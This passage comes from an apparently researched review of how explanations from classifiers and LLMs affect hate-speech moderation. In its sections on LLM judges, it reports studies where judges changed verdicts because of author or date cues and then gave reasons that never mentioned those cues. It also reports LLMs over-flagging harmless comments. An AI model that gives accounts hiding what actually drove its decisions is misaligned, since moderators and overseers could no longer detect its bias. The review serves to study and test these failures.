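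Good tags slowed these people from 27 to 33 seconds per post. Random tags slowed them to 38 seconds without improving accuracy, which suggests that bad tags can waste a lot of time even when they don't mislead people. The tags in the main test may have been better than the model's usual output, because five senior moderators chose the posts from a set that already had tags, and the researchers kept only those on which at least four agreed.

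Carvallo and colleagues also showed some participants the classifier's probability that a post was hateful. These participants were 71% accurate, compared with 67% for those who saw random numbers. Both groups rated the model's certainty about the same, 3.08 and 3.12 out of 5, so they apparently couldn't tell real probabilities from random ones.

### Why experts and crowdworkers may differ

Tags made Snap's moderators faster but no more accurate, while they made Carvallo and colleagues' crowdworkers slower but more accurate. This may be because moderators already know what counts as a dehumanising comparison, so a tag only saves them from looking for it. Someone who has just read the guidelines may learn from the tag that a phrase counts as abuse, and needs time to think about it.

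The same knowledge could protect moderators from bad explanations. A moderator who knows the rule can see that the boyfriend in the travel post is not the target and disregard the explanation. Crowdworkers have less knowledge to check the tag against. Calabrese and colleagues mention earlier research in which wrong free-text explanations changed crowdworkers' minds about whether a post was hateful.

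But none of these experiments gave the same explanations to both crowdworkers and moderators, and the tasks also differed. Carton and colleagues' participants predicted other people's opinions with the help of a classifier that was usually wrong, whereas Snap's moderators applied a familiar rule to posts that nearly always broke it. Either expertise or the material may account for the different results. Moderators might also come to trust tags more after months of mostly correct ones, which an experiment with 800 tagged posts per person can't show.

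No later study appears to have tested explanations on professional moderators. In *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), volunteer community moderators thought aloud while using a tool on real cases. The tool predicts which cases moderators are likely to disagree about, so that several of them can review those cases together. The moderators resolved difficult cases more confidently with it, but it didn't explain a classifier's flags. The evidence on how professionals use such explanations therefore still comes from 25 people at one company, who read tags written by other people.

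## Generated explanations of hateful posts

Highlights and tags point to parts of a post, but they can't explain an allusion or suggest what the writer meant. An LLM can do this in a few sentences, but it can also write an equally fluent explanation for the wrong label, as with the comment about the boat, and a moderator may not notice.

### One comment, two convincing reasons

Suppose that a user writes, "'No ——s on our street.' Somebody sprayed that on our wall last night. Sums this town up." In the original, an ethnic slur stands in place of the dash. The platform bans slurs but lets people quote them to report or condemn them. An LLM that has to explain why the comment breaks the rule might write:

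> The comment repeats a slur and a demand to keep an ethnic group out of the neighbourhood. The writer expresses no disagreement, and "Sums this town up" presents the demand as what the whole town thinks.

Given the opposite label, it might write:

> The slur is in quotation marks, and the writer attributes it to whoever sprayed the wall. "Sums this town up" is a bitter remark about local racism, so the writer is quoting the slur to condemn it.

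Both reasons describe the words accurately, but they differ on whether "Sums this town up" expresses approval or disgust. The phrase could express either, and neither reason includes evidence of what the writer felt, so a moderator would need other information to choose between them.

| What to check | Evidence for removing the comment | Evidence for leaving it up |
|---|---|---|
| The rest of the thread | The writer adds, "About time someone said it" | The writer asks whether anyone saw who did it |
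| The account's other posts | The writer uses the slur as an insult | The writer describes being a target of racism |
| Any attached photo | The writer poses happily beside the graffiti | The writer is scrubbing it off |
| The wording of the exception | It requires the writer to make the condemnation clear | It also covers plain reporting |

Neither of the two reasons includes the exception's wording, which could decide the case. Under one version of Meta's hate-speech policy, people could quote slurs to condemn or report them, but they had to make their intent clear, and Meta might remove the post if they didn't. Under that policy, a moderator who can't tell what the writer meant may remove the comment, even if the slur was aimed at the writer's own family.

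Moderators can't always make these checks. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, has described a case in which Meta's software flagged one image in an eight-image Instagram post. The moderator could not see the other seven images, decided that the flagged one broke the rules and removed it. A second reviewer agreed. Meta restored the image after the Board took up the case, and the Board found that the post qualified for the exceptions for condemning slurs and for using them in an empowering way. An LLM given only the flagged image would have lacked the same context as the moderator, but could still have written a confident explanation.

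People sometimes overlook context that is available to them. In an earlier Oversight Board case, a user had written that they wanted to reclaim the slurs in their pictures and did not condone them. Meta explained that its decisions to remove the post were based on the pictures.

Software also misclassifies posts that quote slurs. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that language models failed to distinguish using harmful words from mentioning them, so they flagged posts that argued against hate speech. Prompts that taught the distinction reduced these errors. Classifiers can also miss texts that do use slurs. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) tested simple classifiers on 144 texts in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The best one flagged none of the 72 texts that condemned a slur, but missed 14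 of the 72 that used one.

### How far GPT-3's reasons moved people

In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) measured how people's judgements change when they read an argument for one label. GPT-3 is now very old, so the results are a poor guide to how well current models write, but the experiment is unusual in testing arguments for both labels on every post.

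The researchers took 100 tweets from HateXplain, a public collection in which three people had labelled each post. The labellers had agreed on 50 of the tweets and split two to one on the other 50, where the majority decided the label. GPT-3 received each tweet with four worked examples and one of three kinds of prompt:

- a short question asking why the tweet was hateful, or why it was non-hateful;
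- the same question followed by "Let's think step-by-step", which produced longer reasons;
- a question about the tweet's context, with no mention of a label.

The 2,400 respondents, recruited online in the United States, each rated how hateful one tweet was on a scale from 1 to 5. Some saw no explanation, while others saw a reason for one label, reasons for both labels, or the context. People who saw an explanation also rated its fluency, informativeness, persuasiveness and soundness on the same scale.

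GPT-3's short explanations of why hateful tweets were hateful scored 3.85 for fluency and 3.70 for soundness. For harmless tweets, its short explanations scored higher when they wrongly called the tweets hateful (3.91 for fluency and 3.49 for soundness) than when they correctly called them harmless (3.33 and 3.14). A team that chose explanations by these ratings would therefore have preferred the wrong ones for harmless tweets. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the harmless tweets contained slurs or swearing, which made it harder for GPT-3 to explain why they were harmless.

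The reasons also changed how hateful people thought the tweets were.

| What people read | Harmless tweets | Hateful tweets | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.16 | 3.96 | 0.80 |
| Short reason for the right label | 2.73 | 3.94 | 1.21 |
| Short reason for the wrong label | 3.64 | 3.57 | −0.07 |
| Step-by-step reason for the right label | 2.69 | 4.39 | 1.70 |
| Step-by-step reason for the wrong label | 3.25 | 3.81 | 0.56 |
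| Short reasons for both labels | 3.14 | 3.97 | 0.83 |
| Step-by-step reasons for both labels | 3.13 | 4.11 | 0.98 |
| Context | 2.82 | 4.05 | 1.23 |

Without an explanation, people rated hateful tweets 0.80 points more hateful than harmless ones. Short explanations supporting the wrong label eliminated this difference, while those supporting the right label increased it by half. An explanation can therefore help or harm a moderator's decision depending on whether its label is right, which the moderator doesn't yet know.

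### Why ratings don't predict the effect

The most highly rated reasons did not change people's judgements the most. For hateful tweets, the short reasons for calling them harmless scored only 2.33 for persuasiveness, yet lowered the hatefulness score by 0.39. The step-by-step reasons were rated more persuasive (2.79) but lowered the hatefulness score by only 0.15, which could be chance. The context explanations got the lowest persuasiveness scores, but people who read them still separated hateful from harmless tweets about as well as people who read correct short reasons.

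Wang and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step reasons for calling hateful tweets harmless had little effect because they were convoluted and people found them unsound. But respondents rated those reasons sounder (2.88) than the short ones (2.35), so this probably isn't why. The step-by-step reasons were much longer, and some people may not have read to the conclusion.

A persuasiveness rating may reveal little about how much an explanation influences readers. One tweet suggested that somebody should ban the Nazis before worrying about the tweeter's own posts. Three people who saw no explanation scored its hatefulness 2, 2 and 4. Three others read the GPT-3-generated claim that the tweet "downplays the severity of Nazi ideology" and scored it 4, 1 and 4, so the majority judgment changed from harmless to hateful. These three rated the explanation's persuasiveness at only 2 on average. The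 change could also be chance, since different people judged the tweet each time.

The same problem affects the paper's best-known result, that GPT-3's explanations led people to misclassify about 20% of tweets. Wang and colleagues counted a tweet as misclassified when the majority of three people who had read an explanation disagreed with the majority of three others who hadn't. Some of these majorities would have differed even if nobody had read an explanation, especially since the original labellers had disagreed on half the tweets. Comparing two groups without explanations would have shown how often this happens. The changes in average scores are better evidence, because the researchers tested whether they could be due to chance.

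Wang and colleagues recommend showing reasons for both labels. This kept the average scores from moving much but did little to help people separate hateful tweets from harmless ones. The step-by-step version worked best as judged by the number of changed majorities, but it averaged 173 words, and 69 of the 300 people who received it didn't scroll down to read it all. Snap's moderators, who spent about 18 seconds on a post, would not have had time to read it.

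The respondents were also members of the public, not professional moderators. Wrong tags didn't measurably reduce the accuracy of Snap's professional moderators, but nobody has shown whether professionals would resist a misleading but well-written paragraph equally well.

### Showing the stereotype a post implies

*BiasX* (2023) tested explanations on posts that people often misjudge. Some express a stereotype without any offensive words. In one, a woman asks for "one of the boys" to carry something too heavy for her. An explanation of this post would name women as the target and state the implied stereotype that they are weak. Others contain a lot of swearing but no prejudice, and the explanation points this out.

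The researchers asked 454 crowdworkers to act as moderators and judge the same 30 posts: ten easy ones, ten subtly toxic ones and ten harmless ones that looked toxic. A toxicity classifier had misclassified the 20 hard posts. One group saw no explanation, another saw only the name of the targeted group, a third saw explanations by GPT-3.5, which is now an old model, and a fourth saw the researchers' own explanations.

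| Type of post | GPT-3.5's explanations that were correct | People's accuracy with GPT-3.5's explanations | People's accuracy with the researchers' explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly toxic | 60% | 56.4% | 64.1% |
| Harmless but toxic-looking | 90% | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Easy | 100% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| All 30 posts | 83.3% | 77.4% | 80.4% |

Compared with no explanation, the researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points overall, 7.2 on subtly toxic posts, and 7.7 on harmless posts that looked toxic. People judged the easy posts almost perfectly with either kind of explanation, so there was little room for improvement on those.

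It is less clear whether GPT-3.5's explanations helped. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.4 points on subtly toxic posts. But if the researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 points to 64.1%, accuracy without explanations was 56.9%, slightly higher than the 56.4% with GPT-3.5's. The figures may have been scored differently, since participants had four options, from allowing a post to blocking it. Either way, GPT-3.5's explanations made little difference on average.

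This average combines large gains and large losses on individual posts. Without an explanation, 60.3% of people failed to flag a post that expressed a stereotype about transgender people. GPT-3.5's explanation raised accuracy on this post by 20.5 points, slightly more than the researchers' explanation did (18.4). GPT-3.5 wrongly explained that another toxic post was harmless, and accuracy on that post was 39.8%, compared with 55.4% without an explanation.

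Participants rated the two sets of explanations similarly despite the difference in quality. GPT-3.5 was wrong about four of the ten subtly toxic posts, but 77.1% of those who read its explanations agreed that the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, compared with 78.1% of those who read the researchers' explanations.

Even with the researchers' explanations, more than a third of the judgements on subtly toxic posts were wrong by the study's standard. Some of these may have been reasonable disagreements with the study's labels. It labelled a joke about incest in Alabama toxic and a joke about Jesus and a nail gun harmless, and people can understand an explanation of either joke without accepting the label.

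Both kinds of explanation added four to five seconds to the median time per post. Showing only the name of the targeted group added about four seconds without making people more accurate, which fits Carvallo and colleagues' finding that tags for the group a post was about hardly helped. Of the people who saw only the group's name, 56% found the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who saw full explanations.

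*BiasX* suggests saving time by showing explanations only for hard posts. But the researchers used a classifier's mistakes to find their hard posts, and a platform can't do that for new posts because it doesn't know the correct labels. It would need another sign of difficulty, such as moderators' disagreement about similar posts.

### Experts are harder to please

Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues (2024), in *Is Explanation All You Need?*, asked 15 AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they would find a system that explains its abuse labels, then showed them examples and asked again. Usefulness ratings fell by 47.78% and trustworthiness ratings by 64.32%. The explanations came from four open models, the best known being a small version of Llama 2, so current models might disappoint experts less.

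When asked which errors were most common, four of the 15 experts named faulty logic, such as contradictions, three named vagueness, and two named cultural bias, such as stereotypes in the explanation itself. Eleven wanted explanations that were plausible and helpful to a human reader, while only three wanted explanations that were faithful to the model's reasoning.

People may judge explanations better when they already know the posts well. *Explain the Flag* (2026) had 18 annotators, who had also worked on the dataset the posts came from, rate explanations from a system that used either Claude or Llama-based models. They rated the content of explanations lower when the label was wrong, although they still found the writing acceptable. They also noted that the explanations sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was. Because the annotators already knew the posts, their ratings don't show whether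 a moderator seeing a post for the first time would spot a wrong label.

### Automatic scores that favour vague explanations

Developers often use software to rate explanations because asking people is slow. One option is a reward model, which gives a text a score meant to reflect what people prefer. Developers use these scores to train LLMs, so qualities that a reward model scores too low may become rarer in the LLM's writing.

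*HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models undervalue explanations that state an offensive stereotype. One of its examples is the joke "Dark humour is like a job. Not everyone gets it", which links dark-skinned people to unemployment. An explanation that states this link repeats an ugly idea, but a moderator can check it against the joke. That makes it much more useful than a politer explanation that says only that the joke "may be offensive to some groups".

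In one study, four LLMs explained 30,899 posts, each at three levels of information. At the lowest level, the LLM saw only the post. At the middle level, it also saw whether people had labelled the post offensive, and at the highest, it also saw the targeted group and the stereotype that people had identified. Two existing reward models scored the explanation written with the most information above the middle one in only 28% and 23% of comparisons. LLM judges chose it in 11%, although some of the remaining comparisons may have been ties. Sanitised versions of explanations received 37% higher rewards on average than the originals.

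People, by contrast, slightly preferred fuller explanations. In a test with 200 posts, they preferred the explanation with the most information to the middle one for 59% of the offensive posts, but ranked all three explanations in the expected order for only 21%. Random ranking would produce that order about 17% of the time. Vecchi and colleagues also trained a new reward model, which scored the fullest explanation above the middle one in 79% of comparisons. This is unsurprising, since they trained it on the assumption that fuller explanations were better.

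People in this test ranked explanations by how well they fitted the post. They didn't use them to make decisions, so the study doesn't show that stating the stereotype helps moderators. *BiasX* gives some reason to think it does, provided the explanation names the right stereotype. An LLM in a real queue would have to guess the stereotype, whereas the fullest explanations in *HARM* started from notes written by people.

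### Arguments for and against, when the AI is wrong

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test of Wang and colleagues' idea of showing both sides. They studied users who report posts, not moderators who review them. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content, and a report must explain why the content is illegal. Facebook's German reporting form requires users to choose from a long list of criminal-law provisions.

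The experiment had 450 participants in Germany, each of whom saw a feed of 12 posts. Two were illegal, for example because they incited hatred or advertised drugs. Participants had to report these, choose the correct provision and explain their choice. They were in three equal groups:

- one group had no help from AI;
- another saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short reason;
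- the third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted.

In both groups with AI, the help pointed to the right provision for one illegal post and a wrong one for the other. The wrong provision could be similar to the right one (such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred), related but too broad, or irrelevant. In the group with arguments for and against, the researchers gave the wrong provision stronger supporting arguments than the alternatives.

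| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

When the AI was wrong, arguments for and against raised accuracy by 28 percentage points compared with a single suggestion. They helped most when the AI's suggestion was nearly right, the kind of error that lowered accuracy most among people who saw one suggestion. They helped less when the suggestion was irrelevant, probably because people could more easily see that it was.

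When the AI was right, people who saw a single suggestion were 4.7 points more accurate, though this difference could be due to chance. If both differences are real, the better design depends on how often the AI is right. With *p* as the share of correct advice, a single suggestion is more accurate when 4.7*p* > 28(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 86%. This threshold is rough because the 4.7-point estimate is so uncertain. The calculation also gives every mistake equal weight, although choosing a neighbouring provision does less harm than sending a report to the wrong department.

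Only one of the two designs highlighted a provision in advance, and people often accept a default, so the benefit may not come from the arguments themselves. Testing a version with one suggestion and no highlighting would help separate these effects. The accuracy tests compared the two kinds of AI help only with each other, so they don't show how much better either was than no help.

Better choices didn't lead to better written reports. Two trained coders rated participants' own explanations, and the differences among the three groups were small enough to be chance. The results therefore don't support the warning in the paper's abstract that a single suggestion can make these explanations worse. Arguments for and against didn't make people more restrained either. When the wrong provision was too broad, 91.7% of people who saw the arguments chose a severe penalty such as removal, compared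 with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could also be chance.

The researchers tested the AI's help on two posts, both illegal, so participants only had to work out which law applied. A moderator looking at the graffiti comment has to decide whether it breaks a rule at all, and this experiment doesn't show whether arguments on both sides would help with that.

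## Whether an LLM judge's explanation states its real reasons

An LLM judge chooses the label it explains, unlike an LLM that is given a label and argues for it. Its explanation may state its real reasons, but nobody can tell by reading it. Researchers therefore change something that shouldn't affect the label and see what happens to the label and the explanation.

### Testing a judge with one comment

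Suppose a platform wants to test an LLM judge on the comment "We're full. Send them back on the boat they came in on." The platform's rule is the same for everyone, so it shouldn't matter who wrote the comment. The test has four steps:

1. Write two prompts that contain the same policy and the same comment.
2. Add a different sentence about the author to each prompt. This sentence is the cue.
3. Compare the two verdicts.
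4. If they differ, check whether the reasons mention the author.

The judge might give these invented answers.

| Cue | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A doctor wrote this comment." | Allowed | "The comment expresses frustration with immigration policy and pressure on local services." |
| "An unknown user wrote this comment." | Violation | "The comment demands the removal of refugees as a group." |

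Only the cue differs, so it appears to have changed the verdict, but both reasons discuss only the comment. A moderator who saw either reason could not tell that the author's job had mattered. If the first reason had added "and a doctor is unlikely to mean this as abuse", the judge would be just as biased, but the moderator could see the bias and ignore it.

If both verdicts had been the same, the explanation could have left out the author without being misleading. But the test can only expose unfaithful reasons. Matching verdicts wouldn't prove that the stated reasons were faithful, because the judge might be responding to some other cue, such as bad spelling.

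LLMs can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive evidence about faithfulness. The platform should run each prompt many times. If the judge finds a violation in 48 of 100 runs with the doctor and 52 with the unknown user, the difference is probably chance, but 20 and 80 would be hard to explain by chance. The paper also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate, so a platform that adds "give a reason" to its prompt should measure the judge's accuracy again.

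### Two judges that never mentioned the cue

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, ran this kind of test on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are no longer current models. The judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, all written by people, and gave a brief reason for each choice. The researchers added a sentence about when each text was written (1950 or 2025) or who wrote it (a human, an expert, an LLM or an unknown source), then swapped the two sentences and asked again.

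| Texts | Judge | Chose the first text when it was "new" | Chose the first text when it was "old" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | GPT-4o | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Answers | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| Stories | GPT-4o | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

The first row means that in at least 30 of the 100 pairs, GPT-4o chose whichever answer had the "new" label. For each of those pairs, it wrote one reason for preferring the first answer and another for preferring the second.

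The stated author also affected the judges' choices. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when it was labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% when the labels were swapped. Gemini chose the first story 83% of the time when it was labelled "human" and the other "LLM", and 61% when the labels were swapped. Some of the other differences were only three to seven points, too small to mean much with 100 pairs.

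None of the reasons mentioned a cue. The judges wrote about qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness instead.

The cues had some relevance to the factual questions, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date and an expert is more likely to be right. A judge could justifiably take this into account, but it should then mention it in its explanation. The prompt may have discouraged this by asking why the chosen response was better, rather than what had influenced the choice. Many verdicts also stayed the same after the swap, and in those cases an explanation that left out the cue may have been faithful.

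The judges also gave the verdict before the reason, so the reason couldn't have shaped the verdict. Having a judge reason first may not make it more likely to mention its cues. Marioriyad and colleagues describe earlier research in which reasoning models often followed a hint about the answer but rarely mentioned it in their step-by-step reasoning. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested further judges, including Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, and also found that they often changed their verdicts without mentioning the cue, though they occasionally mentioned it on factual questions.

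### Writing down the evidence first

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a remedy as well as the problem. Five small open models, with seven to nine billion parameters, acted as judges and compared two summaries of the same document. In the main experiments, the same LLM had written both summaries, so they were usually similar in quality. When two people checked 100 pairs, one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

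The remedy, called Proof-Before-Preference, requires the judge to write notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before giving a verdict, and to quote the words that support each note. The judge then scores each summary from these notes, without changing them or adding new evidence. The scores determine the verdict, and the judge's one-sentence justification has to refer to the notes.

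The researchers compared this with asking for a direct verdict and with a prompt that only named the four criteria. The table shows the results of 1,000 comparisons for one judge, Gemma-2-9B. One summary was labeled as written by an LLM and the other as written by a traditional program.

| Method | Labels | Preferred summary 1 | Preferred summary 2 | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | None | 540 | 460 | 0 |
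| Direct verdict | Summary 1 "LLM" | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct verdict | Summary 2 "LLM" | 800 | 200 | 0 |
| Criteria named | None | 97 | 63 | 840 |
| Criteria named | Summary 1 "LLM" | 680 | 105 | 215 |
| Criteria named | Summary 2 "LLM" | 683 | 107 | 210 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | None | 34 | 29 | 937 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | Summary 1 "LLM" | 39 | 36 | 925 |
| Proof-Before-Preference | Summary 2 "LLM" | 39 | 38 | 923 |

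The labels clearly changed the verdicts when the judge didn't have to write its evidence first. Naming the criteria wasn't enough to prevent this. With Proof-Before-Preference, the labels made almost no difference. The other four judges showed the same pattern.

It is less clear why the labels had this effect. If Gemma simply favoured summaries labelled "LLM", swapping the labels should have moved its preference to summary 2, but it still chose summary 1 in 800 cases. Two of the other judges chose summary 1 every time, whichever way round the labels were. Perhaps the presence of any label pushed these models towards one option.

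Tapwal and colleagues found that the judges substantially rewrote their explanations when the verdict stayed the same. The wording was closer to a description of the label that the cue favoured than to a description of the other label in about 43% of Mistral's explanations, 25% to 35% of Llama's, and at most about 10% for the other three judges. Working out how much of this came from the labels would require the same figures for explanations written without them. The study also didn't count how often explanations mentioned the labels, so its results aren't directly comparable with the zero in *The Silent Judge*.

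The test also favors Proof-Before-Preference, because a judge that called everything a tie would look perfectly stable. Ties were usually right here, but a moderation judge has to decide whether a post breaks the rule or send it to a person. The judge could also see the labels while it wrote its notes, so a stronger cue might influence which words it quoted. The researchers report no confidence intervals, and they describe stability under changing cues as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

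Still, the method would suit moderation. For the boat comment, the judge could first note that "them" probably means refugees, that "Send them back" is a demand to remove them, and that nothing in the comment suggests the author is quoting someone else. The result would resemble a structured explanation, and a moderator could check each note even if she didn't trust the verdict.

### When the cue is another model's score

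On a platform, an LLM judge is more likely to see another model's score than a false publication date. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a score influences the judge in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Anchoring is the tendency to move an estimate towards a number one has just seen, even if the number is uninformative.

Eight models scored the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. One version of the prompt included a note that described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 and its pass rate by 14 points, while Llama 3.1 8B's results hardly changed.

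The size of the earlier score may matter less than its presence. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 usually gave a 5 without the note and a score between 4 and 5 with it, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The note also gave the attempt number, so the score may not have caused the whole effect.

The researchers then used 441 real messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting away from the rules or prohibited. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 labelled 48 of these 222 correctly when it didn't see the classifier's label, but only 25 when the prompt included that wrong label. On the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the prompt included a made-up wrong label.

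A warning to ignore earlier judgements helped in some cases. With the warning, GPT-4.1 was 74.4% accurate on those 219 messages whether or not it saw the wrong label. But even with the warning, it corrected only 22.5% of the 222 original errors when it saw the wrong label, compared with 29.7% when it didn't. The warning also did not reduce the drop in scores on the one text where the researchers tried it. Kapetanovic and colleagues therefore think the most direct protection is to leave irrelevant earlier judgements out of the prompt.

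They tested the judges' verdicts, not the reasons given for them. Still, an LLM that sees "Hate speech, 0.83" before it judges the boat comment seems likely to agree with the classifier more often, and then explain why. A moderator seeing a matching score and explanation could easily mistake them for two independent opinions.

A platform can avoid this by having the LLM judge the post before it sees the classifier's score. Software can then compare the two labels and flag any disagreement for the moderator. If the platform only wants an argument for the classifier's label, the LLM has to see that label, but the interface should present the result as an argument rather than a second opinion.

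Adding another LLM to check the explanation may not help much either. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models whether answers to questions about images were correct. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when a short justification appeared beside the answer. They also rejected fewer correct answers (12.6% instead of 23.3%), so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. As in the invented table of 100 posts in the first section, the accuracy figure doesn't show the large fall in errors caught.

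Not every model showed this effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 67.7% of wrong answers with the justifications and 61.5% without them, while GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 38.5% with them and 28.1% without. A platform that wants one LLM to check another's reasons would therefore have to test the particular model it plans to use, on moderation cases instead of images.

### Stock reasons for flagging harmless comments

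*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied comments that LLMs flag as toxic although people had judged them harmless. About half of the comments that GPT-4o wrongly flagged contained no offensive words, so the cause of the flag was often not obvious.

The researchers asked GPT models why they judged comments as they did. They wanted a vivid description of who might have written each comment and in what situation, but the models tended to give much the same formulaic reply. For "Can you read?", the reply was that the writer probably wanted to belittle or mock another person's understanding or intelligence. For "I hope you have no children in school", the reply was that the writer was probably trying to insult or belittle someone's parenting abilities or intelligence. Neither reply explains why the model ruled out an innocent reading,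 such as an optician asking "Can you read?" to check someone's eyesight.

The paper shows examples but doesn't count how many of the reasons were formulaic. The prompt also began "Explain why the following comment is toxic", which didn't allow for the flag being a mistake. Although the model was explaining its own verdict, its task was much the same as that of a second LLM given a label to defend. A fairer prompt would ask for the strongest evidence on each side and let the model revise its verdict.

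A cue test found that political phrases affected the models' decisions, an influence that didn't appear in the stock reasons. The researchers put a phrase such as "In a discussion about politics" before each of 5,000 harmless comments. Compared with a neutral phrase, mentioning politics raised the share that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly flagged by 0.90 percentage points. Mentioning Republicans raised it by 1.16 points, or 58 comments, and mentioning Democrats raised it by 0.38 points. The effects on GPT-4 Turbo were smaller, at 0.26 points for politics and 0.16 for Republicans, with no change for Democrats.

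These effects are modest, and a topic can legitimately change what a comment means. But a difference between the two parties is harder to justify, and no moderator could discover it by reading explanations one at a time.

### What two products provide

Moderators can already get both kinds of explanation from commercial developers. The policy-following model gpt-oss-safeguard is an LLM judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announces it in two sizes, and OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* says the model provides its full chain of thought, the step-by-step text it writes before its answer. OpenAI also offers ready-made policies for the model, including a set on teenagers' safety in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

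Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* says the chain of thought lets developers see how the model reached each decision. That may be true, but none of the experiments in this section tested gpt-oss-safeguard. A developer could test this by adding the sentence about the doctor to a thousand comments, counting how many labels change, and checking how often the reasoning mentions the doctor.

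*Model Explainability With Text Moderation* (2024), from the moderation software company Hive, describes a service that explains scores a classifier has already given. The classifier scores a text's severity from 0 to 3 in categories such as hate and bullying. The explanation service takes the text, the category and the score, and returns a written reason for the score.

Hive presents these reasons as a way to understand why its classifier gave a particular score. But the three inputs contain no information about which words affected the score, so the explainer has to generate a reason that fits. Hive built the explainer by fine-tuning "the original model" on examples labelled by native speakers. Its description doesn't make clear whether the original model was the classifier. If it was, the two may respond to similar words, which would make the explanations more faithful than an unrelated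 model's.

A customer could test the service's explanations, because the score is one of the inputs. She could submit the boat comment twice under "hate", once with a score of 3 and once with 0. If the service explains both scores with equal confidence, its explanations justify whatever score it receives.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Cue tests check whether an explanation leaves out something that influenced the model's output. Other researchers test whether an explanation helps people predict what the model will do with a slightly different input, a property called counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a classifier flags a comment mainly because it contains the word "boat", but the LLM-written explanation says the comment demands the removal of refugees. A reviewer who reads that explanation might expect the classifier to flag the same demand without the word "boat", and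 could be wrong.

| New comment | Prediction based on the reason | Result if "boat" drives the score |
|---|---|---|
| "We're full. Put them on the next plane home." | Flag | No flag |
| "The ferry's full. They'll have to take the next boat." | No flag | Flag |

A moderator who believed the reason would be wrong both times unless the classifier did respond to demands for removal, in which case she would be right and would have learned something about the model.

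Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether GPT-4's explanations helped 28 volunteers predict its answers. Each volunteer saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a related follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. For example, the first question might be "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and the follow-up "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" In the second phase, volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

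With explanations, people's accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. This fits the earlier evidence that fluent text can persuade people whether or not it is right. Hong and Roth warn that their study was too small to measure small effects well.

Explanations improved LLMs' predictions more than people's. They raised a weaker LLM's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. Explanations the model wrote after answering helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning.

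The volunteers' comments suggest that explanations help when they include a criterion that applies to the follow-up question. In one explanation, GPT-4 mentioned that free school lunches go only to eligible students, which a volunteer could apply directly. Explanations were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't addressed. They could also mislead, as when GPT-4 compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and a volunteer therefore predicted that it would judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth use this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's next answer.

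*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results. For every model it evaluated, the model's explanations helped a second model predict its answers to related questions. It also found that models' explanations of their own answers contained information that an outside observer lacked. If this is also true in moderation, a judge's own reason should help predict its future verdicts better than a reason from a separate LLM, which is an argument for the arrangement in gpt-oss-safeguard over the one in Hive's service.

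These results are consistent with the cue tests. A judge might follow the written policy on 95 of 100 comments and let the commenter's job decide the other five. If its stated reasons describe the policy accurately but never mention the commenter, a moderator who believes them will predict 95 verdicts correctly, but someone checking for bias won't learn from them that the commenter's job decided the other five.

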